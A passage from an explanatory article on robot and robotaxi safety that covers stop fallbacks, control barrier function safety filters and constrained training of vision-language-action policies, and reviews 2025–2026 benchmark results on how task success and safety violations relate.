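| An ambulance waits 40 minutes behind a stalled taxi. | No | Yes, but only as a stop |
| A taxi blocks a junction for 90 seconds. | No | No |
| A taxi stands in an ordinary traffic jam for three minutes. | No | Sometimes |

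Stalls may have affected crash rates. Among the types of injury crash for which Waymo gives a reduction, front-to-rear collisions show the smallest, at 48%, and they are the type a stalled taxi is most likely to be in. But Waymo's figures do not separate stalled taxis from those waiting at a red light or those that ran into the car ahead, so the smaller reduction is only a reason to look more closely.

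According to published figures, Waymo's taxis have had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Stalled taxis would have to cause dozens of serious injuries or deaths outside the crash count to cancel that benefit, and no harm near that scale is on record. However, the crash rate is an average over mostly ordinary days, so it doesn't show what would happen if hundreds of taxis stalled during an earthquake.

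### When a plain stop is still the best default

Engineers have good reasons to prefer a plain stop to a more complicated fallback, which can introduce more hazards than it removes. A technician can test a power switch by pressing it, and the hourly failure targets for safety functions apply to it directly. Pulling a vehicle over requires perception, maps and planning, any of which may have caused the emergency, and nobody can test the manoeuvre on every street.

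This argument holds for machines that stay upright and keep hold of their load without power, in places where nobody needs to get past. A fenced arm and a slow warehouse truck in a wide aisle both qualify. The cup robot qualifies when its gripper is empty and it isn't blocking a doorway.

Designers can make stopping safe for more machines by changing the machine or where it operates. They can mount a humanoid's upper body on a wide, wheeled base, or keep robotaxis off roads with nowhere to pull over. Both changes limit what the machine can do, since a wheeled base can't climb stairs and passengers may need to travel on the roads the robotaxi avoids.

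A legged humanoid or a robotaxi in traffic needs a better first response than stopping, but still needs a plain stop as a last resort. If a taxi's steering fails, braking in its lane is probably the best it can do. That is acceptable for one taxi with a rare fault, but much less so when a power cut or a lost connection stops a hundred at once. Testing one taxi at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the backlog in San Francisco.

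## Adding safety limits to a learned policy, and the effect on its tasks

Stopping the robot is the crudest way to keep a learned policy safe. Designers can also correct the robot's dangerous movements while it works, or train it to make fewer of them. In several recent experiments, robots completed about as many tasks with safety limits as without them, and sometimes more. Limits could still reduce the number of tasks a robot completes, because they rule out some ways to reach a goal. The outcome depends largely on whether a safe way to do the task exists and whether the robot can find it.

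### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes and alters any that would break a safety limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*. This function, h(x), depends on the state x, which includes the positions of the robot and the objects around it. The designer chooses h to be negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive in every safe one. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set.

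The filter permits an action u only if

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition therefore never leaves it.

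If the policy proposes the action u_p, the filter looks for the nearest permitted one:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

When the proposed action already meets the condition, the nearest permitted action is the proposed one, and the filter changes nothing.

Suppose the cup robot's arm is moving straight towards a kitchen wall and must stay at least 5 centimetres away from it. If d is the distance from the gripper to the wall in metres, the designer can set h = d − 0.05. When the gripper moves towards the wall at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so ḣ = −v. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes −v + 2h ≥ 0, or v ≤ 2h. The table shows what happens if the policy proposes 0.5 metres per second all the way.

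| Distance to the wall | h (metres) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 cm | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 cm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 cm | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter has no effect until the gripper is 30 centimetres from the wall, and then it slows the arm gradually. Closing the distance from 30 to 6 centimetres takes 1.6 seconds instead of 0.5, so the filter slows the task even when it doesn't block it.

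A steeper α delays the slowdown. With α(h) = 10h, the arm keeps its full speed until it is 10 centimetres from the wall, but then has to brake at 5 metres per second squared instead of 1. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats this choice as a setting that ranges from permissive to early intervention. If the motors can't brake hard enough, the filter may find no action that satisfies both the safety limit and the motors' limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, by Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), studies this problem.

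### How a filter can block a task

Suppose the cup belongs on a narrow ledge that the gripper can reach only by coming within 3 centimetres of the wall. The policy keeps directing the gripper towards the ledge, but the filter holds it 5 centimetres from the wall, and the rollout runs out of time. No policy could finish this task under that limit.

A filter can also stop a robot that has a safe route to its goal. Suppose a round jar stands exactly between the gripper and the goal, and the policy always moves the gripper straight toward the goal. At the edge of the jar's safety zone, the filter removes the part of the motion that points at the jar. The policy proposed no sideways motion, so no motion is left and the arm stops. If the gripper had approached slightly to one side, it would have slid around the jar.

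Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that such stopping points can exist even when the goal is safe and the unfiltered controller always reaches it. Some draw the robot in from nearby, so a small nudge doesn't free it. For a given safe set, the stopping points are the same whatever h and α the designer chooses, so a more permissive α won't remove them. Because the filter checks only the next movement, avoiding these points usually requires a planner that plans further ahead.

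Adding safety limits makes it more likely that a robot will be blocked from finishing its task. *ProbeAct* (2026), which uses barrier functions to help robots recover from failed grasps, warns that a permanent safety zone for every minor error restricts the robot too much and lowers its success rate. Its method therefore adds a zone only after a simpler correction has failed, and switches the safety filter off while the robot grasps and carries an object. That suits recovery from failed grasps, but the cup robot most needs a filter while it is carrying.

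Adding a safety limit can make a robot much less likely to complete its task. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested a filter that works from camera images on a simulated household robot, which had to reach a target location while avoiding hazards. The average penalty for violations per rollout fell from 13.2 to 1.2. But the share of rollouts that reached the target without any violation also fell, from 45% to 24%, because the filter often stopped the robot from finishing. On a fetching task, that share rose slightly, from 15% to 18%.

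### How a filter can raise the success rate

A robot that knocks things over can make its task impossible, for example by tipping a carton in front of the cup it was about to pick up. A filter that prevents the collision also prevents the task failure it would have caused.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *VLSA*, using a filter called AEGIS that can be added to an existing VLA without retraining. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the single most critical obstacle. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth measurements locate it in space. The software then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in separate ellipsoids, and h measures the gap between them.

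Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 LIBERO tasks with obstacles added near the target or in the arm's path. Each policy ran 1,600 rollouts. The table gives results in per cent for the VLA π0.5 when it could both move and turn the gripper.

| Task group | Success, π0.5 alone | Success, with AEGIS | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 59.3 | 68.5 | 14.0 | 68.0 |
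| Goal | 60.0 | 82.8 | 20.0 | 76.5 |
| Object | 57.5 | 72.5 | 18.0 | 71.3 |
| Long | 54.3 | 46.3 | 16.5 | 59.8 |
| Average | 57.8 | 67.5 | 17.1 | 68.9 |

Hu and colleagues attribute AEGIS's gains in task success on SafeLIBERO to the robot leaving its workspace undisturbed. Without the AEGIS filter, the robot often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target, or got stuck against them. The gains did not come merely from avoiding disqualification, because a collision doesn't end a rollout in SafeLIBERO.

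Success on the long tasks fell by eight percentage points. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically and never get back to its task. Task length can't be the whole explanation, because AEGIS raised success on the same tasks from 35.8% to 43.8% when the policy could move the gripper but not turn it.

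The averages also set bounds on how often the robot succeeded without a collision. Without AEGIS, π0.5 did so in at most 17.1% of rollouts, the share that were free of collisions. With AEGIS, it did so in at least 36.4% (67.5 + 68.9 − 100), so the rate of safe successes at least doubled. For the long tasks alone, the same calculation can't rule out a decrease.

Adding safety limits can raise a policy's success rate in a scenario even when most rollouts still include a collision. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) report results for each scenario in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*. In one scenario, π0.5 alone succeeded in 6% of rollouts, and adding AEGIS raised this to 92%. But only 32% of the rollouts with AEGIS were free of collisions, so at least 60% completed the task but had a collision. English and colleagues' own method avoided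 every collision in that scenario and succeeded in 84% of rollouts. Its rollouts averaged 399 steps, more than the 300 that Hu and colleagues allowed, which suggests that the safe route takes longer.

The effect on the task also depends on the quality of the filter. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compared several learned filters that work from camera images. From two of three starting positions, the paper's proposed filter reduced failures and increased successes, while the alternatives reduced failures but made the robot stall more often.

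### Training with a price on violations

A filter leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy will propose the same dangerous movement next time. Constrained training changes the policy itself. The designer defines a reward for completing the task and a cost for each violation, then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ b,

where J_r is the expected reward per rollout, J_c is the expected cost and b is the limit on cost.

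The usual method turns the limit into a price. It trains the policy to maximise

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the software updates the price to

max(0, λ + η(J_c − b)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the policy causes more violations than the limit allows, the price goes up. If it causes fewer, the price goes down, and the policy can pay more attention to the task.

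Suppose the cup robot can take one of two routes. The fast route averages a reward of 0.95 and 3 violations per delivery, and the careful route averages 0.90 and 0.5 violations. The limit is 1 violation per delivery. Leaving out the constant λb, the fast route scores 0.95 − 3λ and the careful one 0.90 − 0.5λ, so the careful route is better once λ exceeds 0.02. Designers who set a fixed penalty would have to guess this threshold. If they guessed 0.01, the robot would keep taking the fast route. An adjustable penalty starts at zero and rises until the robot changes its route.

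The penalty for violations may then rise too far. The careful route stays below the limit, so the penalty falls again, and eventually the robot returns to the fast route. Training can swing between the two routes or settle on a mixture. If the robot takes the fast route in 20% of deliveries, it averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 violation per delivery. This meets the limit, even though one delivery in five contains three violations. Tayal and Nambi identify both the swings and the fact that the limit applies only on average as known weaknesses of this method.

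### What constrained training achieved

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from SafeVLA-Bench, applied constrained training to a VLA that controlled a mobile robot in simulated houses. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The houses contained narrow corners, collections of fragile objects, objects balanced near edges, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. The researchers set the limit on the robot's total penalty for unsafe behavior at 20% of the total for FLaRe, a comparison policy trained only for task success.

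The table gives the success rate in per cent and the average cost per rollout. All four policies began by imitating demonstrations.

| Further training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 13.5 | 86.0 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| For success alone (FLaRe) | 82.2 | 12.4 | 91.2 | 7.1 | 60.5 | 43.4 |
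| With violations subtracted from the reward | 75.0 | 4.8 | 91.8 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 18.2 |
| With an adjustable price (SafeVLA) | 86.5 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 0.4 | 63.7 | 8.1 |

Training for success alone made the robot far better at fetching but tripled its safety violations. With the adjustable penalty, total violations across the three tasks were 84% lower than FLaRe's, and success was about three percentage points higher on average. Subtracting a fixed penalty for violations from the reward also reduced the total, but success fell on two of the three tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried other fixed penalties, and none that met the limit matched the adjustable penalty's success rate.

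Safer behaviour may have helped the robot finish, as it did with AEGIS. Among FLaRe's rollouts, those with more violations tended to fail more often (the correlation between violations and success was −0.39). This doesn't show which caused which, but a robot makes no progress toward its target while it keeps bumping into a corner.

When Zhang and colleagues halved the limit, violations fell further and success dropped only slightly. The training scenes had a much larger effect. A policy trained with the same method, but in single rooms without the special hazards, had a safety cost of 5.0 instead of 1.9 when finding objects, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. On tasks that the robot could almost never complete, FLaRe's average safety cost rose to 71.7, while the SafeVLA policy's was 2.2.

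The SafeVLA policy still averaged a safety cost of 8.1 per fetch, though Zhang and colleagues give 9.0 elsewhere. This meets the limit, but most people wouldn't call it safe. Tayal and Nambi trained a policy with the SafeVLA method and counted only successes without a single violation. By that measure, it succeeded in 59% of navigation rollouts and 34% of fetching rollouts, compared with 45% and 15% for a policy trained without safety costs. The method increased safe successes, but the success rates in the table overstate them.

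Tayal and Nambi's own method, ShieldVLA, learns to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If the robot can, training rewards only the task; if it can't, training rewards only getting back to safety, rather than penalizing violations everywhere. This raised safe successes to 68% in navigation and 49% in fetching. In a different navigation task, Tayal and Nambi used the same safety estimate to penalize violations instead, and safe successes fell from 54% to 33%. The average violation score also rose, from 6.9 to 7.8 per rollout, so the penalty gave worse results for both safety and task success. These comparisons come from ShieldVLA's designers and only from simulation, so they need independent confirmation.

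### Learning from pairs of successes

Constrained training needs a cost signal during many new rollouts. Fan and colleagues used a simpler method, training the policy on comparisons between finished rollouts. They ran π0.5 for 1,600 rollouts on one group of LIBERO tasks and checked each against SafeVLA-Bench's requirements. They then formed 607 pairs. Both rollouts in a pair started from the same state and reached the goal, but only one did so without a violation.

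Direct preference optimisation trains the policy to favour the safe rollout in each pair over the unsafe one. A success rate doesn't show which rollout is safe. Fan and colleagues repeated the training three times with different random seeds and tested each policy on 200 rollouts from new starting states. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Policy | Success | Rollouts without a violation | Unsafe success | Safe success |
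|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 before training | 99.5 | 85.0 | 14.5 | 85.0 |
| After training, mean of three runs | 98.7 | 90.8 | 8.2 | 90.5 |
| After training, best run | 100.0 | 94.5 | 5.5 | 94.5 |

On average, the policy lost 0.8 percentage points of success and gained 5.5 points of safe success. The loss is fewer than two rollouts in 200 and could be chance. Safety improved in all three runs, but by different amounts. The mean implies that the other two runs averaged about 89%, well below the best one, so the mean better predicts what another run would achieve.

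The study covers one policy and one group of tasks, on which the policy already succeeded almost every time. A policy that seldom succeeds would produce few pairs to learn from, because each pair must include a safe success. For the same reason, the method can't teach a safe route that the policy never takes.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a control barrier function | The robot never leaves the safe set. | The robot starts inside it, the filter knows the state and how each action changes it, and a permitted action always exists. |
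| AEGIS | The gripper never hits the chosen obstacle. | The system picks and locates the right obstacle, and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. |
| Constrained training | The average cost stays within the limit. | Training finds a policy that meets the limit, and the robot works in places like those it trained in. |
| Preference training | None | Its evidence is the measured improvement. |

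A filter can tolerate a slightly wrong model of how the robot moves. Suppose the arm sometimes approaches the wall up to 2 centimetres per second faster than the filter commands. The filter's condition can then be missed by up to 0.02 metres per second. With α(h) = 2h, h can fall no lower than −0.02/2, or −0.01 metres, so the gripper stays at least 4 centimetres from the wall instead of 5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. A designer who knows the largest possible disturbance can widen the margin to compensate, in this case by a centimetre.

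Perception errors are harder to handle because the filter relies on the same wrong estimate. If the robot estimates that the wall is 6 centimetres farther away than it is, the filter will let the gripper advance to 5 centimetres from the estimated wall, which is 1 centimetre inside the real one. The arm will hit the wall even though the filter's calculation is correct.

This is roughly what happened with AEGIS. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the assumptions in the table hold, yet 31% of rollouts contained a collision. They attribute most of these to perception errors, in which the system identified the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something.

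Better perception can improve both safety and task success. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters that received the true positions of obstacles with filters that worked from camera images. Robots whose filters had the true positions consistently completed more tasks, and their collision rates were similar or lower.

Constrained training gives a weaker guarantee because it limits violations only on average. The guarantee also covers only the violations that someone has included in the constraints.

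### Avoidable and unavoidable conflicts

A conflict between safety and task success is unavoidable only if no safe way to do the task exists. Otherwise, it arises because the policy hasn't learned a safe way or the filter blocks it.

Most of the conflicts in these experiments seem to have been avoidable. Each of Fan and colleagues' 607 pairs shows that π0.5 could reach the goal safely from a state where it sometimes reached it unsafely. With Tayal and Nambi's camera-based filter, only 24% of navigation rollouts succeeded safely, compared with 68% for ShieldVLA in the same environment, so many of the tasks that the filter blocked must have had a safe solution.

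A single safe success shows that a conflict between completing the task and meeting the safety requirement is avoidable from that starting state. Showing that a conflict is unavoidable is much harder, because a safe route may exist that nobody has found. In a simulated kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, Fan and colleagues found a violation in every successful rollout of every policy, but they warn that this doesn't prove the violation was unavoidable. The policies may all have learned the same avoidable unsafe behavior, or the task may require contact that the safety requirement forbids. If the task does require that contact, someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

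Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, can settle the question in principle. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin that is negative when the robot violates a requirement. Leaving out a discount factor, Tayal and Nambi define the safety value of a starting state as

V(x) = max over all policies of (the lowest ℓ along the way).

If V(x) is negative, even the best policy will eventually violate the requirement. But a value of zero or more doesn't mean the robot can do its task safely, since the policy that keeps it safe may be to stand still. Testing whether safety conflicts with the task requires taking the maximum over only the policies that reach the goal. Computing V exactly requires a model of everything the robot might touch. Tayal and Nambi instead estimate V from camera images, and they acknowledge that the estimate contains errors, so it can't prove that no safe route exists.

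For simple geometry, an engineer can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the only free space on the shelf is a gap 14 centimetres wide, and the cup and gripper together are 10 centimetres wide. The robot's position estimate can be wrong by 2 centimetres, so the designer requires 3 centimetres of clearance on each side. The robot needs 16 centimetres, so more training cannot enable it to put the cup in the gap while keeping the required clearance.

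A more accurate camera could resolve this conflict. If it reduces the position error to half a centimetre, the robot can keep the same spare room as before with 1.5 centimetres of clearance on each side. It then needs only 13 centimetres in total, so there is a safe route for the policy to learn. Using a narrower gripper or asking someone to move a jar would also work. If none of these is possible, the robot should leave the cup on the counter.

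## What robot policies score when task success and safety are measured together

A robot's success rate and safety rate only set bounds on how often it succeeds safely. Several benchmarks from 2026 have measured safe success directly.

### What two separate scores can show

Let S be the success rate and F the share of rollouts without a violation. If S and F add up to more than 100%, some rollouts must belong to both groups, and the overlap is at least S + F − 1. It also can't be larger than the smaller of the two groups. The rate of safe success therefore lies between

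max(0, S + F − 1) and min(S, F).

Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA from the electronics company Xiaomi, succeeded in 81.9% of its rollouts in simulated kitchens and avoided violations in 50.1%. From these two rates alone, its safe success rate could be anywhere from 32.0% to 50.1%. Fan and colleagues, who ran the rollouts, also counted the unsafe successes, and their figures give a safe success rate of 44.2%. The table shows the same calculation for three other policies, in per cent.

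| Policy and setting | Success | No violation | Lowest possible safe success | Highest possible | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, tabletop | 97.6 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 81.9 | 50.1 | 32.0 | 50.1 | 44.2 |
| PRTS, kitchen | 64.1 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 51.2 | 33.7 |
| π0, kitchen | 32.4 | 44.1 | 0 | 32.4 | 20.1 |

The distance between the bounds equals the smallest of S, 1 − S, F and 1 − F. The bounds are therefore close together for VLA-Adapter, which almost always succeeds, but 36 percentage points apart for PRTS, whose rates are both nearer 50%.

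### Measuring how far a robot exceeds a limit

A yes-or-no check treats a contact of 201 newtons against a 200-newton limit the same as one of 500 newtons. To tell them apart, Fan and colleagues write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how a measured quantity behaves over time. Their rule for contact force is

G (f(t) < 200 N),

where f(t) is the largest contact force at time t and G means "at every moment of the rollout". The safety margin is the smallest gap between the limit and the measured force:

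ρ = min over t of (200 − f(t)).

Logicians call this margin "robustness", although it has nothing to do with whether a policy copes with glare.

Some rules apply only part of the time, such as the tilt rule, which applies to a cup only while the robot is holding it. A rollout counts as safe if no rule that applies to the task has a negative margin.

Newtons and degrees don't compare directly, so Fan and colleagues convert each violation to a severity between 0 and 1. They divide the excess by a fixed amount Δ and cap the result:

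severity = min(1, max(0, −ρ)/Δ).

For contact force, Δ is 200 newtons.

| Peak contact force | Safety margin | Violation? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 N | +50 N | No | 0 |
| 201 N | −1 N | Yes | 0.005 |
| 300 N | −100 N | Yes | 0.5 |
| 500 N | −300 N | Yes | 1 |

The Violation Severity Index takes the worst violation in each rollout, counts a rollout without violations as 0, and averages over all rollouts.

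Because of the cap, a contact of 5,000 newtons would score no higher than one of 500. Scores also depend on the choice of Δ. Severity reaches 1 at 400 newtons of force, 30 degrees of tilt or 10 millimetres of movement by a bystander object, so nudging a jar by a centimetre scores as much as a 400-newton blow. Fan and colleagues warn that equal scores don't mean equal harm. The index is more useful for comparing policies under the same rules than for estimating injuries.

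### Results on tabletops and in kitchens

Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, with 800 rollouts per policy. They also ran nine policies on kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, a newer and larger version of RoboCasa, with 900 rollouts per policy. They scored recordings of the rollouts afterwards, so the safety rules did not affect what the policies did.

Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, and each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of its rollouts. The policies ranked differently on success than on safety. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 94.2% of rollouts and avoided violations in 72.0%, while the older OpenVLA succeeded in 69.4% and avoided violations in 77.4%. GR00T-N1.7 still succeeded without a violation more often, in 70.2% of rollouts compared with 58.6%.

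In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful rollouts included a safety violation. The most common violation was a contact force above 200 newtons, which occurred in about a third to a half of all of each policy's rollouts.

The four outcomes are especially useful for comparing two kitchen policies that faced the same starting conditions. The figures are percentages of all rollouts, calculated from the published rates.

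| Outcome | GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 23.1 | 44.2 |
| Unsafe success | 20.0 | 37.7 |
| Safe failure | 28.9 | 5.9 |
| Unsafe failure | 28.0 | 12.2 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 each broke a rule in about half their rollouts, so they look equally good by safety rate alone. But Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has the highest rate of safe success of the nine policies compared. A household that switched to it from GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 would get almost twice as many tasks done safely, with about the same number of unsafe rollouts. Fan and colleagues point out that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first by success but sixth by safety, and that nearly half of additional successes are unsafe. A more capable robot therefore can't be expected to break fewer rules.

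Policies can also differ in how severely they break rules, separately from how often. In the kitchens, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes (12.3% of rollouts) but the highest severity index (0.318). It broke a rule in 55.9% of rollouts, so the average severity of its unsafe rollouts was 0.57 (0.318/0.559), compared with 0.40 for π0.5.

Leaving out rollouts in which the robot touched nothing changed each policy's safety rate by at most 3.8 points in every group of tasks. Inaction therefore doesn't explain these figures, although a policy could achieve a high safety rate by doing nothing.

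### Failed rollouts and task difficulty

Across 18,000 rollouts, Fan and colleagues found safety violations in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. But successes were about five times as common as failures, so roughly two-thirds of all unsafe rollouts counted toward the success rate.

The 58% and 22% figures combine two very different settings. On the tabletop tasks, the published averages imply violations in about 56% of failures and 19% of successes. In the kitchens, across all nine policies, the figures are 57% and 46%, so success was much weaker evidence of a safe rollout there than on the tabletop tasks. The combined gap is large partly because most of the successes came from the tabletop tasks, where violations were rarer.

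Task difficulty can distort comparisons between policies in the same way. Suppose policies A and B each attempt a group of easy tasks and a group of hard ones.

| Tasks | Policy | Success | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 95% | 80% |
| Easy | B | 90% | 84% |
| Hard | A | 60% | 45% |
| Hard | B | 50% | 49% |

On both the easy and the hard tasks, the policy that succeeds more often is less safe. Combining the four rows hides this because the hard tasks lower both success and safety. The rows form six pairs. In the four that compare an easy row with a hard one, the row with more success also has fewer violations, and in the other two it has more. Kendall's τ, a common measure of correlation, is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. Here that is (4 − 2)/6, or +0.33, which could be misread as evidence that more successful policies are safer.

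Fan and colleagues found a milder version of this. Across 76 combinations of policy and task group, success and safety had a correlation of +0.53, but 78% of the pairs used to calculate it compared different task groups. Among pairs from the same group, the correlation was +0.34. Ignoring ties, the more successful of two policies was therefore also the safer one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. The correlation was statistically significant in only two of the five groups, and the most successful policy was also the safest in two.

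If policies commit more safety violations when they fail than when they succeed, we would expect a weak positive correlation between task success and safety. A policy that fails less often would commit fewer violations overall, even if it is no more careful when it succeeds.

### Rules about the order of events

Some hazards depend on what happened earlier in the rollout. If the cup robot handles raw chicken and then picks up a clean bowl, it can contaminate the bowl, even though each action is harmless on its own and the bowl looks the same afterwards. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks for such sequences with finite automata, which are small programs that are always in one of a few states and move between them according to fixed rules. A simplified automaton for the chicken example needs three states.

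| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The gripper touches raw food. | Contaminated |
| Contaminated | The robot cleans the gripper. | Clean |
| Contaminated | The gripper touches a clean dish. | Violation |
| Violation | Any | Violation |

Twenty times per simulated second, the software works out which statements are true, such as "the gripper is touching raw food", and updates the state. The current state records everything that matters to the rule, so the software doesn't need to store the rest of the rollout.

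Huang and colleagues give each rule a recovery condition. When the robot meets it, the automaton returns to its starting state and can count another violation. An ordinary automaton would stay in the violation state until the end of the rollout and miss any later violations. Their full set of 20 rules includes requirements for steady grasps, stable releases and reaching into a drawer only when it is fully open.

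Violations are counted per opportunity, where an opportunity is an event that makes a rule apply. Suppose one robot picks up 100 cups and drops 5, while another picks up 10 and drops 1. The second robot drops fewer cups only because it picks up fewer. Its drop rate is 10%, compared with 5% for the first.

### Success and violations per opportunity

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on LIBERO and five of them on 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365. On LIBERO, policies with higher success rates had far fewer violations per opportunity (r = −0.99). OpenVLA, which had the worst collision record of the seven, may account for much of this correlation, since a single outlier can produce a very strong correlation among so few points.

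In the kitchens, the correlation reversed, and more successful policies tended to have more violations per opportunity (r = +0.66). With only five policies, this correlation is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.97, which is compatible with a strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a moderate negative one. The result therefore doesn't show that more successful policies are more dangerous, but it doesn't support the idea that they are safer either.

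Comparing versions of one model is more informative because fewer things vary. Huang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5 after three courses of training. Its success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, a difference small enough to be chance. The mix of violations did change. The most successful version had about half as many unstable grasps per opportunity as the least successful, but when transferring something, it failed about twice as often to get it into the intended container.

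Counting violations per opportunity can also hide an improvement. For most rules, an opportunity is something a task may require, such as picking up an object, but for the collision rule it is an unintended contact. A robot that bumps into half as many things also has half as many opportunities, so its rate can stay the same. This seems to have happened with GR00T N1.5, because violations and opportunities both fell by 26% between the least and most successful versions. As Huang and colleagues correctly say, each opportunity was as risky as before, but anyone near the robot would face about a quarter fewer violations. A benchmark should therefore report the total number of violations as well as the rate per opportunity.

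Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, which agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that failures are more dangerous. Plating and serving food were exceptions, since successful rollouts of these tasks averaged about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 for all rollouts. The unsafe behaviour may therefore have been part of how the policies reached the goal in these tasks.

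Longer kitchen tasks were also more dangerous. The share of rollouts with a violation rose from 12% for the shortest tasks to 60% for the longest. This was partly because long tasks contain more opportunities for a violation, but the risk per opportunity also more than doubled, from about 0.03 to 0.075. Errors that accumulate over a long task therefore seem to reduce safety as well as success.

### Tasks with an unsafe shortcut

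LIBERO and RoboCasa test ordinary tasks, in which the obvious way to reach the goal may be safe. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 tasks in which the obvious way is unsafe. In one, the robot has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. To do this safely, it must move the bottle first. If it moves the can first, the bottle falls, but a conventional goal check still records a success.

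Each task has a hazard that the robot should deal with before moving the object, while moving it, or when putting it down. Four policies attempted every task 30 times. The table gives their combined results as percentages.

| When the hazard matters | Success | Any violation | Safe success | Successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 30.5 | 91.8 | 3.8 | 87 |
| During the move | 34.8 | 67.9 | 17.1 | 51 |
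| After the move | 35.2 | 52.1 | 5.6 | 84 |
| All tasks | 33.7 | 69.7 | 9.8 | 71 |

Overall, 23.9% of rollouts were unsafe successes, more than twice the share that were safe successes.

Hazards that arise after the move had the lowest violation rate, but 84% of successes on those tasks were unsafe. The violation rate is probably low because in many failed rollouts the robot never put the object down, so it had no chance to leave it unstable. GR00T N1.7 is the clearest example. It had the lowest violation rate of the four policies for these hazards, at 39%, but succeeded in only 11% of all its rollouts and succeeded safely in 2%.

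Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to expose unsafe behavior, so the 71% figure is a poor guide to how often robots would succeed unsafely in an ordinary kitchen. It does suggest that these policies rarely detect when the direct route to a goal is dangerous. They could hardly have learned to detect this from a goal check that passes a run even when the bottle has fallen.

### Telling the robot to be careful

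To test whether mentioning safety in the instruction helps, Luo and colleagues repeated every task with a general reminder to complete it safely, and again with a description of the specific hazard. In the coffee can task, the more specific instruction told the robot not to move the can until it had safely moved the bottle.

| Instruction | Success | Safe success | Any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
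| Task only | 33.7% | 9.8% | 69.7% |
| With a general reminder | 33.7% | 10.1% | 68.9% |
| With the specific hazard | 22.0% | 5.9% | 71.6% |

The general reminder made almost no difference. Describing the hazard lowered both success and safe success, and the share of rollouts with violations during movement rose from 68% to 78%. Policies that lose accuracy when someone rewords an instruction would probably also struggle with two extra sentences about a bottle.

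Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tried safety prompts on one version of GR00T N1.5. Success fell from 43.9% with the ordinary instruction to 26.4% with a short safety prompt and 6.9% with a long one. Violations fell much less, from 71.8% of rollouts to 69.4% and then 65.1%. They call this test exploratory, and elsewhere they report 54.7% success and violations in 35.5% of rollouts for the same version without a safety prompt. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in this test the long prompt improved safety very little, since the policy almost never finished its task and still broke a rule in most rollouts.

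These results concern policies that were not trained to follow safety instructions. Training can work much better than relying on the wording of instructions, as it did in the HazardArena tests.

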